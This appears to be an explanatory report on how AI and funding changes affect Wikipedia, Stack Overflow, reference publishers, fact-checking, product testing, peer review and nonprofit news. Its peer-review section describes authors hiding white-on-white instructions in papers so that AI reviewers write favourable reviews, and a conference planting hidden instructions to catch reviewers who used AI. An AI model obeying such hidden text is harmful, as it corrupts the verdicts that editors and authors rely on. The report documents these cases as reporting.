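The Wikimedia Foundation could pay for about a year and a half of spending with no income, not counting its separate endowment. It spent about $191 million in the year to June 2025, according to an opinion article in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. Its surplus of about $17.6 million was nearly triple the previous year's, Beutler Ink's *Hail to the new chief (executive)* reports. Its audited accounts showed net assets of $271.6 million in June 2024, and its next tax filing showed assets about $25 million higher, according to Beutler Ink's *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might*.

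Two things make the rise in revenue less reassuring. About $5 million of the $20 million increase came from the paid data service that the Foundation sells to large companies, so donations grew more slowly than the total. The financial year also ended in June 2025, so it includes only four of the six months in which the Foundation measured the 8 percent fall. The German figures are better evidence on timing because they cover the whole of 2025. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German branch, forwards a share of the donations it collects in Germany to the Foundation, and that share grew by a tenth while traffic was falling.

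Donations can hold up when traffic falls because so few readers give. If readership fell by 8 percent, the Wikimedia Foundation could keep the same number of donors by persuading 0.55 percent of readers to give instead of 0.51 percent. The people who leave are also probably less likely than average to donate, because AI most easily replaces visits to look up a single fact, and regular readers have more reason to support Wikipedia. But today's regular readers may have begun by looking up single facts, so losing casual visitors could reduce donations years later.

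The signs for editors are worse, but the trouble began before AI answers. Wachs and colleagues cite research from 2013 that had already documented a decline in participation. Since 2016 the number of new accounts has fallen by more than a third while edits have risen, so there are now about twice as many edits for each new account. Bots do some of this work. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that Wikipedia-approved bots made nearly 40 percent of edits in 2024. It also reports more than 600,000 active users, counting every account that made an edit in the past 30 days. The Foundation's estimate of 273,000 editors uses a different method, so the gap between the two figures is not evidence of a collapse.

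Research on whether AI reduces editing is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which both page views and edits fell more for articles that closely resembled ChatGPT's replies. Another review, *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), describes the effects on editing as muted. The Foundation says that the most active volunteers, who handle disputes and vandalism, are not being replaced fast enough.

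Wikipedia seems to need volunteers more than money, and donations don't necessarily fund help for editors. The Signpost (2026) reported in June the end of the Community Tech team, which had built tools that editors asked for. An opinion article in the same newspaper proposes spending a quarter of the Wikimedia Foundation's revenue, about $52 million a year, on supporting contributors.

### What crawlers cost

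AI companies and others use crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages automatically. Seets and colleagues counted more than 88 billion page views from bots in 2025, about half as many as people made. Crawlers cost more to serve than readers do. Readers mostly want the same popular articles, and the Foundation keeps copies of those articles in data centres nearby. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centres. In April 2025 the Foundation said that bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic.

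Crawlers also send back few visitors. Tarkowski and Valdelli cite figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, showing that Google crawled two pages for each visitor it sent to publishers in 2020 and 18 by mid-2025. Henner cites a Cloudflare figure of nearly 50,000 pages per visitor for Anthropic. These ratios do not measure how many visits Wikipedia lost, because they cover all the sites Cloudflare serves and a chatbot can use a page many times after copying it once.

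The direct cost of crawlers is still small next to the Wikimedia Foundation's income. The Foundation spends about $3 million a year on internet hosting, so even if crawlers doubled that bill, its total spending would rise by less than 2 percent. The engineers' time spent identifying disguised bots and keeping the site running when crawler traffic surges probably costs more.

### AI tools for editors

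Korean Wikipedia offers the clearest evidence that AI can help volunteers. One of its editors built WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate English articles and adapt their links and citations. Song and colleagues found that only 55 editors used it in its first ten months, but it accounted for 11.1 percent of new articles and 27 percent of the text editors added. Articles made with WikiVault were longer than others and attracted more readers.

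The editors could not review articles as fast as the tool produced them, so they organised extra reviews and eventually limited its use. They also found that translations carried over English Wikipedia's choices about what to include and how to present it. A Korean reader might then find the same emphasis in two encyclopedias and take it for independent agreement. Most of the 55 editors were experienced and could spot such problems, so the results may not apply to beginners. English Wikipedia is stricter and allows language models only under narrow conditions. Its administrators can quickly delete AI-written pages that no person has reviewed.

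### The fall in Stack Overflow's questions

Stack Overflow opened in 2008. Programmers who searched for an error message usually found that somebody had already asked about it on the site, and the company sold advertising to businesses that wanted to reach these programmers. Volunteers wrote the answers and earned reputation points, which employers could see.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In a 2024 study, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on similar forums that ChatGPT should have affected less. They used Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, because the early version was poor at advanced mathematics. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen about 25 percent relative to those forums. This is probably an underestimate, since some people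 in Russia and China got around the restrictions and some mathematicians used ChatGPT.

The comparison matters because Stack Overflow was already shrinking, as Wachs and colleagues point out. Anyone relying on a simple count would have attributed all of the decline to ChatGPT. The decline has since become far steeper. Wachs and colleagues found about 3,600 new questions a day in mid-2022, or around 110,000 a month, but there were fewer than 5,000 in all of December 2025.

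A 2024 study by Gordon Burtch and colleagues, cited by Wachs and colleagues, found no comparable drop in Reddit's programming communities after ChatGPT's release. This is probably because people also go to Reddit for company and opinions, which a chatbot replaces less well. Stack Overflow discouraged small talk and would close questions that invited opinion, which made it a better reference work but gave its users less reason to stay once they could get answers elsewhere.

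### Which questions disappeared

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to sort a sample of 54,600 Python questions from Stack Overflow by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15 percent to 54 percent. The programs people pasted into their questions also became more complex, which supports the classifier's result. The fall in easier questions came almost entirely from topics that the site already covered heavily, such as loops and text matching.

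These are shares of a much smaller total. If the same shares applied to the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,500 a month to fewer than 2,700. Programmers now ask far fewer hard questions in public, even though hard questions dominate those that remain.

Stack Overflow's archive loses little when people stop asking basic questions on well-covered topics. Such questions mostly repeated earlier ones, and volunteers spent hours marking them as duplicates. But the posts lost after ChatGPT arrived included useful material from the start. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back as much as beginners and that the average votes on posts did not change. Average votes should have risen if the lost posts had been mostly poor duplicates.

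*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) notes that fewer public questions could mean that people are solving the same problems in private chats and company wikis. The knowledge would then still exist, and AI companies may learn from the chats. But other programmers couldn't find the answers, correct them or see that they were out of date, so the effect on oversight would be much the same as if the discussions had stopped.

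Kallel and El Louadi discuss a 2026 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, in which AI gives people good answers to their own problems and so reduces the effort that adds to shared knowledge. In Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version, next year's stock of knowledge is this year's stock, minus the share that goes out of date, plus what people add. A stock of 100 stays steady if a tenth goes out of date each year and people add 10. If additions then fall by a quarter, the stock declines towards 75 but is still about 90 after five years. If they fall by 95 percent, it declines towards 5 but is still about 61 after five years. Stack Overflow's archive could therefore stay useful for years after most contributors have left.

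In the full model, whether collapse occurs depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when AI improves. Kallel and El Louadi stress that nobody has measured this for society as a whole. People might also use the time they save to work on harder problems in public.

### Who still answers

Kim and colleagues compared users' activity in the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after. People who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and posted more answers, which increasingly resembled ChatGPT's. The people who asked the questions accepted a smaller share of these answers as solutions. Users who had mostly answered questions posted fewer answers, but a larger share were accepted. So the most trusted contributors did less, while others used AI to write less useful answers. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers soon after ChatGPT appeared, but could not enforce the ban perfectly.

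A drop in visitors can also discourage the contributors who remain. In an experiment that ended shortly before ChatGPT's release, Wachs and colleagues gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions and followed 22,856 users. Over the next four weeks, 18.4 percent of users who received an upvote answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3 percent of those who did not. Much of the difference arose because upvoted questions were more visible and so more likely to be answered, and people who had received help were more likely to give it. With fewer people on the site to vote and reply, new users have less reason to become contributors.

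### How the company now earns its money

Stack Overflow cut 28 percent of its staff in October 2023. Its owner, the technology investor Prosus, had bought it for $1.8 billion in 2021, when the public site was still busy. The company still sells advertising. It also charges businesses for a private version, where employees can ask and answer questions about their employer's own software, and licenses the public archive to AI companies, including OpenAI since 2024.

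Stack Overflow's private subscriptions don't depend on visits to its public site, so they could pay for that site's upkeep, much as advertising did. But businesses that pay for an internal site don't particularly need the public one, so the company could let it decline without losing those customers. Licensing gives the company a better reason to maintain the public site, because the archive loses value each year without new answers. The volunteers who write those answers aren't paid from either source of income.

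### Britannica, Merriam-Webster and Westlaw

Commercial reference publishers pay their editors. Britannica stopped printing its encyclopedia in 2012, when the printed sets brought in less than 1 percent of its revenue and teaching materials for schools brought in most of it. School sales helped pay for an encyclopedia that many people now read free online, on pages with advertisements. Britannica's subsidiary Merriam-Webster also runs a free dictionary website. An AI answer can define a word or summarise an encyclopedia entry completely, so these sites are among the easiest for AI to replace.

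In September 2025 Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, in federal court in New York. They alleged that it copied their articles, took visitors who would have brought them advertising and subscription income, and attributed invented statements to them. As an example of copying, they cited Perplexity's definition of "plagiarize", which matched Merriam-Webster's. In March 2026 they sued OpenAI over its use of their material.

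Copyright protects a definition's wording but not the meaning of the word. Even if Britannica won both cases, a chatbot could lawfully explain in its own words what "plagiarize" means, and the dictionary would still lose the visit. A victory would help publishers most if courts held that AI companies need permission to copy articles for training, because they could then charge for that permission.

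*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* went further in the courts. American judges' opinions are free for anyone to copy. Thomson Reuters pays lawyers to read them and write headnotes, short summaries of each legal point, and sells access through its Westlaw database. Lawyers use headnotes to find relevant cases, and Westlaw shows them whether a later court has overruled a decision. Accurate citations benefit clients, judges and opposing lawyers who pay Westlaw nothing.

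Ross, a start-up, built a legal search tool that used AI but did not generate text. It trained the tool on questions and answers that a contractor had written using headnotes. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed the next year, citing the cost of the case. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its defence of fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Bibas gave Ross credit for not showing the headnotes to its users, but he gave more weight to the fact that Ross had used them to build a competing product and that its copying could harm a potential market for AI training data. Ross appealed, and the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit heard the case in December 2025.

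The ruling protects Thomson Reuters from a competitor that copied its headnotes, but it doesn't stop an AI company from writing its own summaries of the free opinions. Customers' fear of mistakes is a stronger defence for Thomson Reuters. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A lawyer who could face that penalty has a reason to pay for a database that somebody checks. Thomson Reuters also sells its own AI tools, which can draw on the headnotes, so AI could increase the value of its editors' work.

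### The four questions for each kind of reference work

Wikipedia depends on visits to its site for most of its money and most of its new editors. Donations supplied roughly nine-tenths of the Wikimedia Foundation's revenue in the year to June 2024, and nobody has a duty to donate or edit. AI can replace a visit to look up a fact, but it is much worse at replacing the work of agreeing on facts in public, which chatbots themselves rely on. AI makes translation easier and may help to find errors, but it also produces text that volunteers have to review. The Foundation has enough money to spend several years adjusting, so a shortage of experienced editors is the more immediate danger.

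Of the three arrangements, Stack Overflow has lost the most checking. Its public site depended on visitors for advertising revenue and for questions to answer, and most of those questions now go to AI. The company has some reason to keep the site running because it sells the archive, but contributors have no duty to write for it and now have fewer readers. Moderators have fewer duplicate questions to close and more AI-written answers to catch.

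How much AI threatens a commercial publisher's funding depends on its customers. Britannica's and Merriam-Webster's free sites depend heavily on visits from people who can ask AI instead, although Britannica also earns money from sales to schools. Westlaw's editors depend on subscriptions from lawyers, who have a professional duty not to cite false cases but no duty to use Westlaw. AI can draft headnotes cheaply, but Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, still has to pay someone to check them against the opinions because its customers are paying to avoid errors.

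## Fact-checking, product testing and scientific peer review

Fact-checkers, product testers and peer reviewers examine new claims, such as a viral post, a maker's description of a vacuum cleaner or a scientist's unpublished result, whereas reference works mostly record what others have established. A social media company has paid for much of the fact-checking, shops pay for many product tests, and universities pay for most peer review without recording the expense.

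### Meta's fact-checking programme

In 2016, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began paying outside organisations to check posts. Its partners chose suspicious posts, published articles about them and sent Meta the links. Meta labelled the false posts, linked them to the articles and showed them to fewer people. The programme did not cover politicians' own statements, so it worked as a cross-subsidy for organisations that mainly wanted to check politicians. Meta's payments for checking hoaxes helped to pay staff who also checked speeches.

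Nearly 160 fact-checking projects, about a third of those active worldwide, belonged to Meta's programme in early 2025, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries, reports that Meta provided an average of 45.5 percent of their revenue in 2024 and 34.3 percent in 2025. These figures average the organisations' percentages, so they are not Meta's share of the sector's total revenue. The 2025 averages for all sources add up to about 128 percent, although each organisation's answers were supposed to add up to 100. The answers to a separate question about Meta are clearer. Of the 85 organisations that responded, 32 got more than half their revenue from Meta, including 18 that got more than three-quarters.

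In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end the programme in the United States, and accused fact-checkers of political bias. PolitiFact reported that the decision affected ten American partners and that Meta had similar arrangements in about 119 countries. The loss resulted from one company's decision to stop paying, not from AI, and organisations that depended on its contract had little other income.

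### Fact-checkers after the American decision

Outside the United States, Meta renewed many contracts to the end of 2026, often for significantly less money, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. In the network's survey, 45 percent of organisations said their revenue fell in 2025, and 38 percent cut full-time staff. About three-quarters called themselves financially vulnerable or in crisis. Meta was not the only cause. The closure of USAID, the US government's aid agency, removed grants in the same year, and TikTok's fact-checking programme also supplied a smaller share of revenue.

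Some organisations depended on the platforms for almost all their income. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing in 2025 after losing its income from Meta and TikTok (Ryan 2026, *2026 census*, the next edition of the Duke count). Meta had also been the main source of revenue for the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center (Francisco 2026, *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*).

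Yet most projects survived. Ryan counted more than 30 that stopped in 2025 and 10 that started, which left 437 active in June 2026, about 4 percent fewer than a year earlier. These figures don't reflect staff cuts at the projects that carried on. The network's survey suggests that projects with fewer staff covered less, since the share of organisations checking claims fell in every subject surveyed, including from 75 to 56 percent for climate science. Audiences grew at 62 percent of the organisations, but 96 percent charge nothing for any of their fact checks, so a larger audience brings in little money by itself.

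Meta's replacement is Community Notes, in which users write the corrections and a note appears only if contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. In September 2026 Meta began testing the system in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Meta hopes the notes will make its paid fact-checking programme unnecessary but has set no date, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Fourteen organisations in the region take part in the paid programme.

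Notes and fact checks seem to cover different posts. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that only 3 percent of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025 carried a note, compared with 20.5 percent on X. Meta replied that it labels twice as many American posts on a given day as it did under its old fact-checking programme, and that its notes system is newer than X's. Meta could be labelling more posts while missing most of those AFP debunks, since volunteers pick the posts that interest them. Mantzarlis has a stake in the argument, having helped to start the fact-checking programme in 2016.

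Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, pointed out that volunteers' notes often rely on professional fact checks and urged Meta not to treat notes as a replacement, Geo News reported in *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). If Meta stops paying for the fact checks, the volunteers will have fewer reliable sources to cite.

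Some evidence suggests that the paid checks worked. A researcher from Sciences Po, a university in Paris, spent 18 months working as a fact-checker at AFP and recorded how 944 hoaxes spread. According to Indicator's account of the resulting working paper, fact-checking can reduce the reach of false posts, and some of the reduction may come from users rather than Meta's algorithm. The comparison group was made up of similar hoaxes that the team had left alone, either for lack of time or because it could not find firm proof. Hoaxes that are hard to disprove may spread differently from the rest, so the estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised trial.

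Meta's share of fact-checking organisations' costs ranged from nothing to nearly everything. AI can already do parts of the work, and 53 percent of organisations in the survey had built it into their routines, mostly for research and translation. AI also creates more content to check, and half of the organisations called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge. Of the four questions, fact-checking is weakest on duty. Meta left Brazil out of the Latin American test, which Ivan Paganotti, a journalism researcher at the University of São Paulo, attributes to Brazilian rules that make platforms control false content (Reta, 2026, *Checagem profissional de conteúdo nas redes vive crise na América Latina*). In the European Union, which also regulates platforms, Meta still uses outside fact-checkers, according to its own report on disinfocode.eu. Regulation may therefore give Meta a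 reason to keep paying, but Meta also pays in many countries without such rules, so the pattern is only suggestive.

A few organisations might find customers of their own. *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that Peter Erdelyi, a Hungarian media executive, suggested fact-checkers monitor false claims for insurers or train clinics. An insurer would pay for checks on health scares but would have less use for a check on a mayor's speech.

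### Commissions on product reviews

Product testing keeps manufacturers honest in a similar way. A tester who measures how long a battery lasts can show that the maker's claim is false. The maker may then improve the next model, which also benefits buyers who never read the review.

Many review sites, including Wirecutter, which is part of the *New York Times* bundle, depend on affiliate commissions. The review links to a shop using a code that identifies the site, and the shop pays the site a percentage of the price if the reader buys. The reader pays nothing extra. If a site spends $20,000 on buying and testing air purifiers and recommends a $200 model, a 4 percent commission earns it $8 per sale, so it needs 2,500 sales to recover its costs. If one visitor in 20 buys, it needs 50,000 visitors.

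An AI answer can break this link even when it relies on the review. Someone who asks which air purifier is best for a small bedroom mainly wants a name and a price, and a chatbot can take both from the sites that did the testing. The reader then buys directly from the shop. If half of the 50,000 visitors stop coming, the site earns $10,000 and loses $10,000 on the test. A competitor that spends $500 rewriting the manufacturers' descriptions needs only 1,250 visitors to break even. Falling traffic therefore hurts careful testers more than sites that don't test products.

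Shops pay commission for sales rather than for testing, so the money may go to someone other than the review site. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting some ChatGPT users buy products inside the chat, with the merchant paying OpenAI a fee. Shops also commonly credit a sale to the last link the buyer clicked, which favours coupon and cashback sites that people visit just before paying. According to the trade site webhosting.today (2026), the affiliate market is still growing and is worth about $13.8 billion in 2026, but the money is moving from review sites to such platforms and to individual online creators. Henrichs (2026), in *As the New AI Reality Bites, Affiliate's Winners Are Already Emerging*, also expects cashback and coupon sites to gain.

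### Measured losses at review sites

Growtika, a marketing agency, has estimated how many visits the large technology sites and Wirecutter get from search engines in the United States each month.

| Site | Peak monthly search visits | Later monthly search visits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechRadar | 15.6 million | 4.0 million (January 2026) | −74% |
| Wirecutter | 15.9 million (April 2025) | 8 million (after mid-2025) | −50% |
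| CNET | 20.3 million | 10.7 million (January 2026) | −47% |
| PCMag | 12.7 million (July 2025) | 7.4 million (January 2026) | −41% |

Comparing a site's best month with a later one exaggerates the decline, and Wirecutter's best months were unusual. In late 2024 Google penalised the shopping pages of Forbes and CNN, many of which came from outside contractors, and Wirecutter picked up some of their readers. Wirecutter later dropped in Google's ordinary rankings for many searches and out of the top 100 for some, according to the search consultancy GSQi, which found that it also appeared less often in AI Overviews. At least part of Wirecutter's decline would probably have happened without AI answers.

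Affiliate revenue also dropped 24 percent at Future, the British owner of TechRadar, in the first half of its 2026 financial year, webhosting.today reports. At the American publisher Penske Media, which is suing Google over AI Overviews, it has fallen by more than a third since late 2024. Brooker (2025) reported in *Google AI Overviews 'leading to affiliate revenue drop of 20-40%'* that Paul Cunliffe, who advises publishers on affiliate sales, blamed AI Overviews for falls of 20 to 40 percent at some publishers. These figures come from people in the trade and have no comparison group. The randomised experiment on AI Overviews is better evidence that they do damage, but its results do not show shopping searches separately.

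Wirecutter is looking for income beyond affiliate revenue. In October 2026 it launched the Hall of Fame Awards, a list of 50 products it has recommended for at least six years running, and the list and related coverage drew more than 3 million page views, according to Guaglione (2026), in *Inside Wirecutter's push to diversify beyond affiliate revenue as AI reshapes discovery*. Sponsors, including financial firms and makers of packaged household goods, paid to appear with the list. Sponsorship income depends less on search, but it gives a reviewer a new reason to be gentle with sponsors whose products it might test, and readers have to trust that it won't be.

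### Consumer Reports and Which?

Consumer Reports in the United States, founded in 1936, and Which? in Britain, founded in 1957, are non-profits that buy the products they test and pay for the tests mainly with members' subscriptions. Both also earn some money from links to shops, and Which? charges manufacturers to display its Best Buy logo, but most of their subscription income does not depend on whether anyone clicks on a link in a given month.

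Affiliate commissions limit what a review site can afford to publish, because the site earns money when a recommendation leads to a sale but nothing when a warning stops one. In April 2019 Consumer Reports linked the Rock 'n Play, an inclined baby sleeper made by Fisher-Price, to at least 32 infant deaths. Within days Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million of the sleepers. An affiliate site would have earned nothing from that investigation, except perhaps from parents who clicked through to buy a different cot. Most of the families who benefited were not Consumer Reports members, so the members were subsidising them.

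AI could also reduce the membership income of product-testing organisations. Many people probably join when they need a car or a washing machine and stay because cancelling is a nuisance. If a chatbot answers the question that would have made them join, the organisation loses years of fees. This loss appears more slowly than lost commissions, so the organisation has more time to adapt. The remaining members are likely to be those who value independence enough to pay for it.

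Commissions have paid for most of the testing at free review sites, and AI can already pick a product, which is what many readers came for. It cannot weigh a vacuum cleaner or run a dishwasher 300 times, so it depends on other people's measurements or on customers' comments, some of which are fake. Nobody has a duty to pay for tests. A shop that sells ten brands cares little which one a customer buys, and a manufacturer would rather choose its own tester. AI saves testers some time comparing specifications and writing up results, but the products, laboratory and technicians cost as much as before.

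### Who pays peer reviewers

Before publishing a paper, a scientific journal usually sends it to two or three researchers in the same field, who look for errors and advise the editor on whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Journals seldom pay these reviewers, who do the work partly in their evenings and partly in hours that their universities pay for out of tuition fees, government funding and research grants.

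If a lecturer costs a university £70,000 a year and works 1,700 hours, ten five-hour peer reviews cost the university about £2,000, which doesn't appear in any budget. Balazs Aczel and colleagues estimated in 2021 that researchers worldwide had spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020, equivalent to about 60,000 full-time jobs. They valued the American share at over $1.5 billion. Publishers then charge universities to read the papers, or authors to publish them, so part of the universities' subsidy goes to commercial companies.

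Peer reviewers were already scarce before chatbots. Publons, a company that recorded researchers' reviews, found that editors needed 1.9 invitations to obtain one review in 2013 and 2.4 in 2017. Mark Hanson and colleagues calculated that the main databases indexed about 47 percent more articles in 2022 than in 2016, while the number of scientists able to review them grew much more slowly. Pressure on researchers to publish and publishers' interest in selling more articles explain this growth better than AI does, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period.

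AI has since made papers quicker to write. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for words such as "delves" that suddenly became common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release, and estimated that researchers had used language models on at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts published in 2024. Many of these researchers were probably only correcting their English. But a reviewer can no longer take fluent writing as a sign that somebody spent time on the work.

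The reviewing load is heaviest at AI conferences, which serve the role in computer science that journals serve in other fields. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received about 9,500 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. If each paper needs four reviews and each review takes three hours, the 2025 conference needed about 260,000 hours of unpaid work within a few weeks. Much of the increase comes from the growth of the field, and nobody has separated that from the effect of AI writing tools.

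### AI reviewers

Overworked reviewers have turned to AI without always disclosing it. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had substantially altered between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text in reviews for several AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024. For ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, the detection company Pangram classified about 21 percent of some 76,000 reviews as wholly written by AI. Pangram sells the detector and will have misclassified some reviews, but the trend matches the earlier research.

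Some authors have tried to manipulate AI reviewers with hidden text. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers with concealed instructions, for example in white letters on a white background, to write a favourable review. Organisers have also used hidden text to detect AI use. In 2026 ICML, a machine-learning conference, let some reviewers use AI and had others agree not to. It hid instructions in the papers that would make a chatbot include particular phrases in its review, and rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by reviewers it caught breaking the agreement.

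Open experiments have gone better. At ICLR 2025, organisers randomly chose about 20,000 reviews to receive private comments from an AI system, which flagged vague or mistaken criticism before authors saw it. People still evaluated the papers themselves. Of the reviewers who got comments, 27 percent revised their reviews, and judges who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative.

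The AAAI conference gave every paper that reached full review for its 2026 meeting one clearly marked AI review, without a score, alongside the human reviews. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on technical accuracy and some other measures. However, people who answer such surveys are not a random sample, and authors may favor an AI reviewer because it cannot reject their papers.

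Human peer review is also inconsistent. In 2021 NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23 percent of the papers, and about half of those accepted by one were rejected by the other. An AI review doesn't have to be perfect to improve on that. The danger is that one model's mistakes would replace many people's different mistakes, especially if authors have used the same model to find and remove whatever it objects to. A model that reads only the manuscript also can't tell whether the experiment took place.

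### What keeps reviewing going

University salaries cover nearly all the cost of peer reviewers' time. AI threatens those salaries only indirectly, if students pay less for teaching or if universities employ fewer researchers because software does some of their work. Reviewers' workload is the more immediate problem. AI can provide a useful first reading but can't take responsibility for a verdict, and growth in submissions can add more work than AI saves.

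Reviewers have their own reasons to continue, such as seeing new work early and keeping on good terms with editors. Some conferences require authors to review other people's papers. Paying reviewers seems to help only a little. When the journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered some reviewers $250, 53 percent accepted the invitation, compared with 48 percent of those offered nothing. A publisher that paid $250 for each of three reviews would spend $750 on each paper reviewed, including those it rejects, and would probably pass the cost back to universities in higher fees.

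Thousands of universities pay the salaries of peer reviewers, so no single employer could end peer review as Zuckerberg ended Meta's American fact-checking programme. Research funders come closest to having that power. In February 2025 the US National Institutes of Health tried to cap the overheads it pays on research grants at 15 percent, far below what many universities received, but courts blocked the cap. Even that cap would have squeezed reviewing only along with everything else universities do. Of the three, fact-checking remains the most exposed to one funder's decision. Product testing is the most exposed to AI, because a free review site earns commission only if readers visit, and a chatbot can now give them the test results without a visit.

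## Donations, memberships and endowments

Meta paid fact-checkers and shops pay review sites for their own reasons, and they can stop when those reasons change. An oversight body can instead ask the people who value its work to pay for it. Most people who benefit give nothing (Wikipedia gets one donation for every 200 readers), but one person who cares a great deal can cover the cost for thousands of others.

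Many supporters give small sums once or every month, often as members. Wealthy people and foundations give larger sums, usually for a fixed period. Some gifts go into an endowment, a fund that an organisation invests, spending only part of the return. Newsrooms often combine large and small gifts through matching, in which a big donor promises a dollar for every dollar readers give, up to a limit. More than 1,200 local funders supported such campaigns in 2025, according to the *NewsMatch 2025 Annual Report* from the Institute for Nonprofit News, a network of several hundred newsrooms.

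Whether gifts can replace a lost cross-subsidy depends on how large they are compared with the lost revenue, how long they last, and whether donors can influence the work.

### ProPublica

ProPublica is an American newsroom that does only investigative reporting and publishes all of it free. It has more than 180 editorial staff. Members of Consumer Reports are buying access to test results, but a donor to ProPublica gets nothing that other readers can't have. ProPublica's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives these preliminary figures:

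| Source | Revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Foundations | $21.7 million |
| Individuals giving $10,000 or more | $19.5 million |
| Individuals giving less than $10,000 | $16.5 million |
| Board members and related grants | $8.3 million |
| Other grants and gifts | $3.2 million |
| Earned income and interest | $1.2 million |
| Total | $70.5 million |

It spent $51.3 million, nearly two-thirds of that on news staff pay. Some of the revenue was for a five-year expansion, so the surplus leaves less spare money than it appears to.

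When ProPublica began in 2008, the Sandler family supplied 93 percent of its money. Their share had fallen below 10 percent by 2018, and more than 80,000 people and organisations gave in 2025. ProPublica still relies most on large donors. The $19.5 million in the second row came from individuals who gave $10,000 or more each, so there must have been fewer than 2,000 of them. They gave more than all the smaller donors together.

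Copying does less harm to a newsroom funded by donations than to a commercial paper, which loses readers when its work is copied. ProPublica encourages other outlets to republish its articles, which they did 3,236 times in 2025, because its donors pay for reforms rather than page views. An AI answer that repeats a ProPublica investigation should therefore do it less harm than it would a commercial paper, provided that future donors still learn who did the reporting. So far ProPublica's own audience has grown. It reached 4.3 million visitors a month in 2025, up 42 percent in a year when the audiences of most large news sites were shrinking.

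### Nonprofit newsrooms and what newspapers lost

INN (2026) estimates that its members, excluding public broadcasters, took in more than $750 million in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024. They employed the equivalent of about 5,000 full-time staff. Foundations supplied 48 percent of the money and individuals 33 percent. Advertising, subscriptions, events and other sales brought in 17 percent.

American newspapers' annual advertising revenue fell by $23 billion between 2000 and 2010, about 30 times what newsrooms in the Institute for Nonprofit News (INN) now receive each year. Newspapers have lost more than 270,000 jobs since 2005 (Metzger, 2025, *State of Local News Report*), or 54 for every job at an INN newsroom.

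Those comparisons exaggerate the loss to journalism. If newspapers spent 14 percent of their revenue on editorial work, as Varian's slides suggest, they spent about $8 billion on it in 2000. INN members devote 62 percent of their spending to editorial work, which would be $465 million even if they spent everything they received. Gifts have therefore replaced about a twentieth of what newspapers once spent on journalism, and less after inflation. Much of the old spending went on sport and entertainment, so the share of accountability reporting replaced is probably higher, but nobody has good figures for it.

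Although the total grew, the median newsroom's revenue fell from $532,000 to $525,000 in 2025. Median spending was $449,000, so an investigation as expensive as the *News and Observer*'s probation series would take nearly half of a typical newsroom's annual budget.

A newsroom funded by donations depends heavily on a few major donors. *Revenue & Expenses* (Holcomb, 2026) reports a median of five major donors and 317 small ones per newsroom, with average gifts of $32,000 and $110. At those averages, the major donors would give $160,000 in total and the small donors about $35,000. Losing one major donor would cost the newsroom almost as much as losing every small one.

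### Where new outlets open

Metzger counted more than 300 local news start-ups over five years. Most are digital, and more than 90 percent of digital-only local news sites are in metropolitan counties. The counties that support them tend to be richer and better educated. Median household income is $61,595 in counties with no local news, compared with $77,719 nationally, so those counties have fewer people who could make the gifts a new outlet needs.

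Counts of new outlets are a poor guide to how many survive. The number of stand-alone digital sites rose from 662 to 695 in the year to 2025, but that is the net result of openings and closures, and it includes newspapers that had stopped printing. The median INN newsroom is nine years old, so many last, although this figure comes from a survey of current members, which leaves out those that closed. New ones are appearing more slowly. Nine INN members began publishing in 2025, compared with about 20 a year in 2019 and 2020.

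Those that survive can do valuable work. *Santa Cruz Local*, a small Californian newsroom, found that a city policy gave immigration agents access to licence-plate data in violation of state law, and the city's contract was cancelled after a public outcry, according to Press Forward's *Helping communities build durable local news* (2026).

### Press Forward

Press Forward, a network of foundations, began in 2023 with 22 funders and a goal of investing $500 million in American local news over five years. By November 2026 it had 144 funders and had invested nearly $600 million, according to Press Forward's *Changing How America Funds Local News* (2026). Its 50 local chapters supplied $87.2 million of this, including $53 million in the past year.

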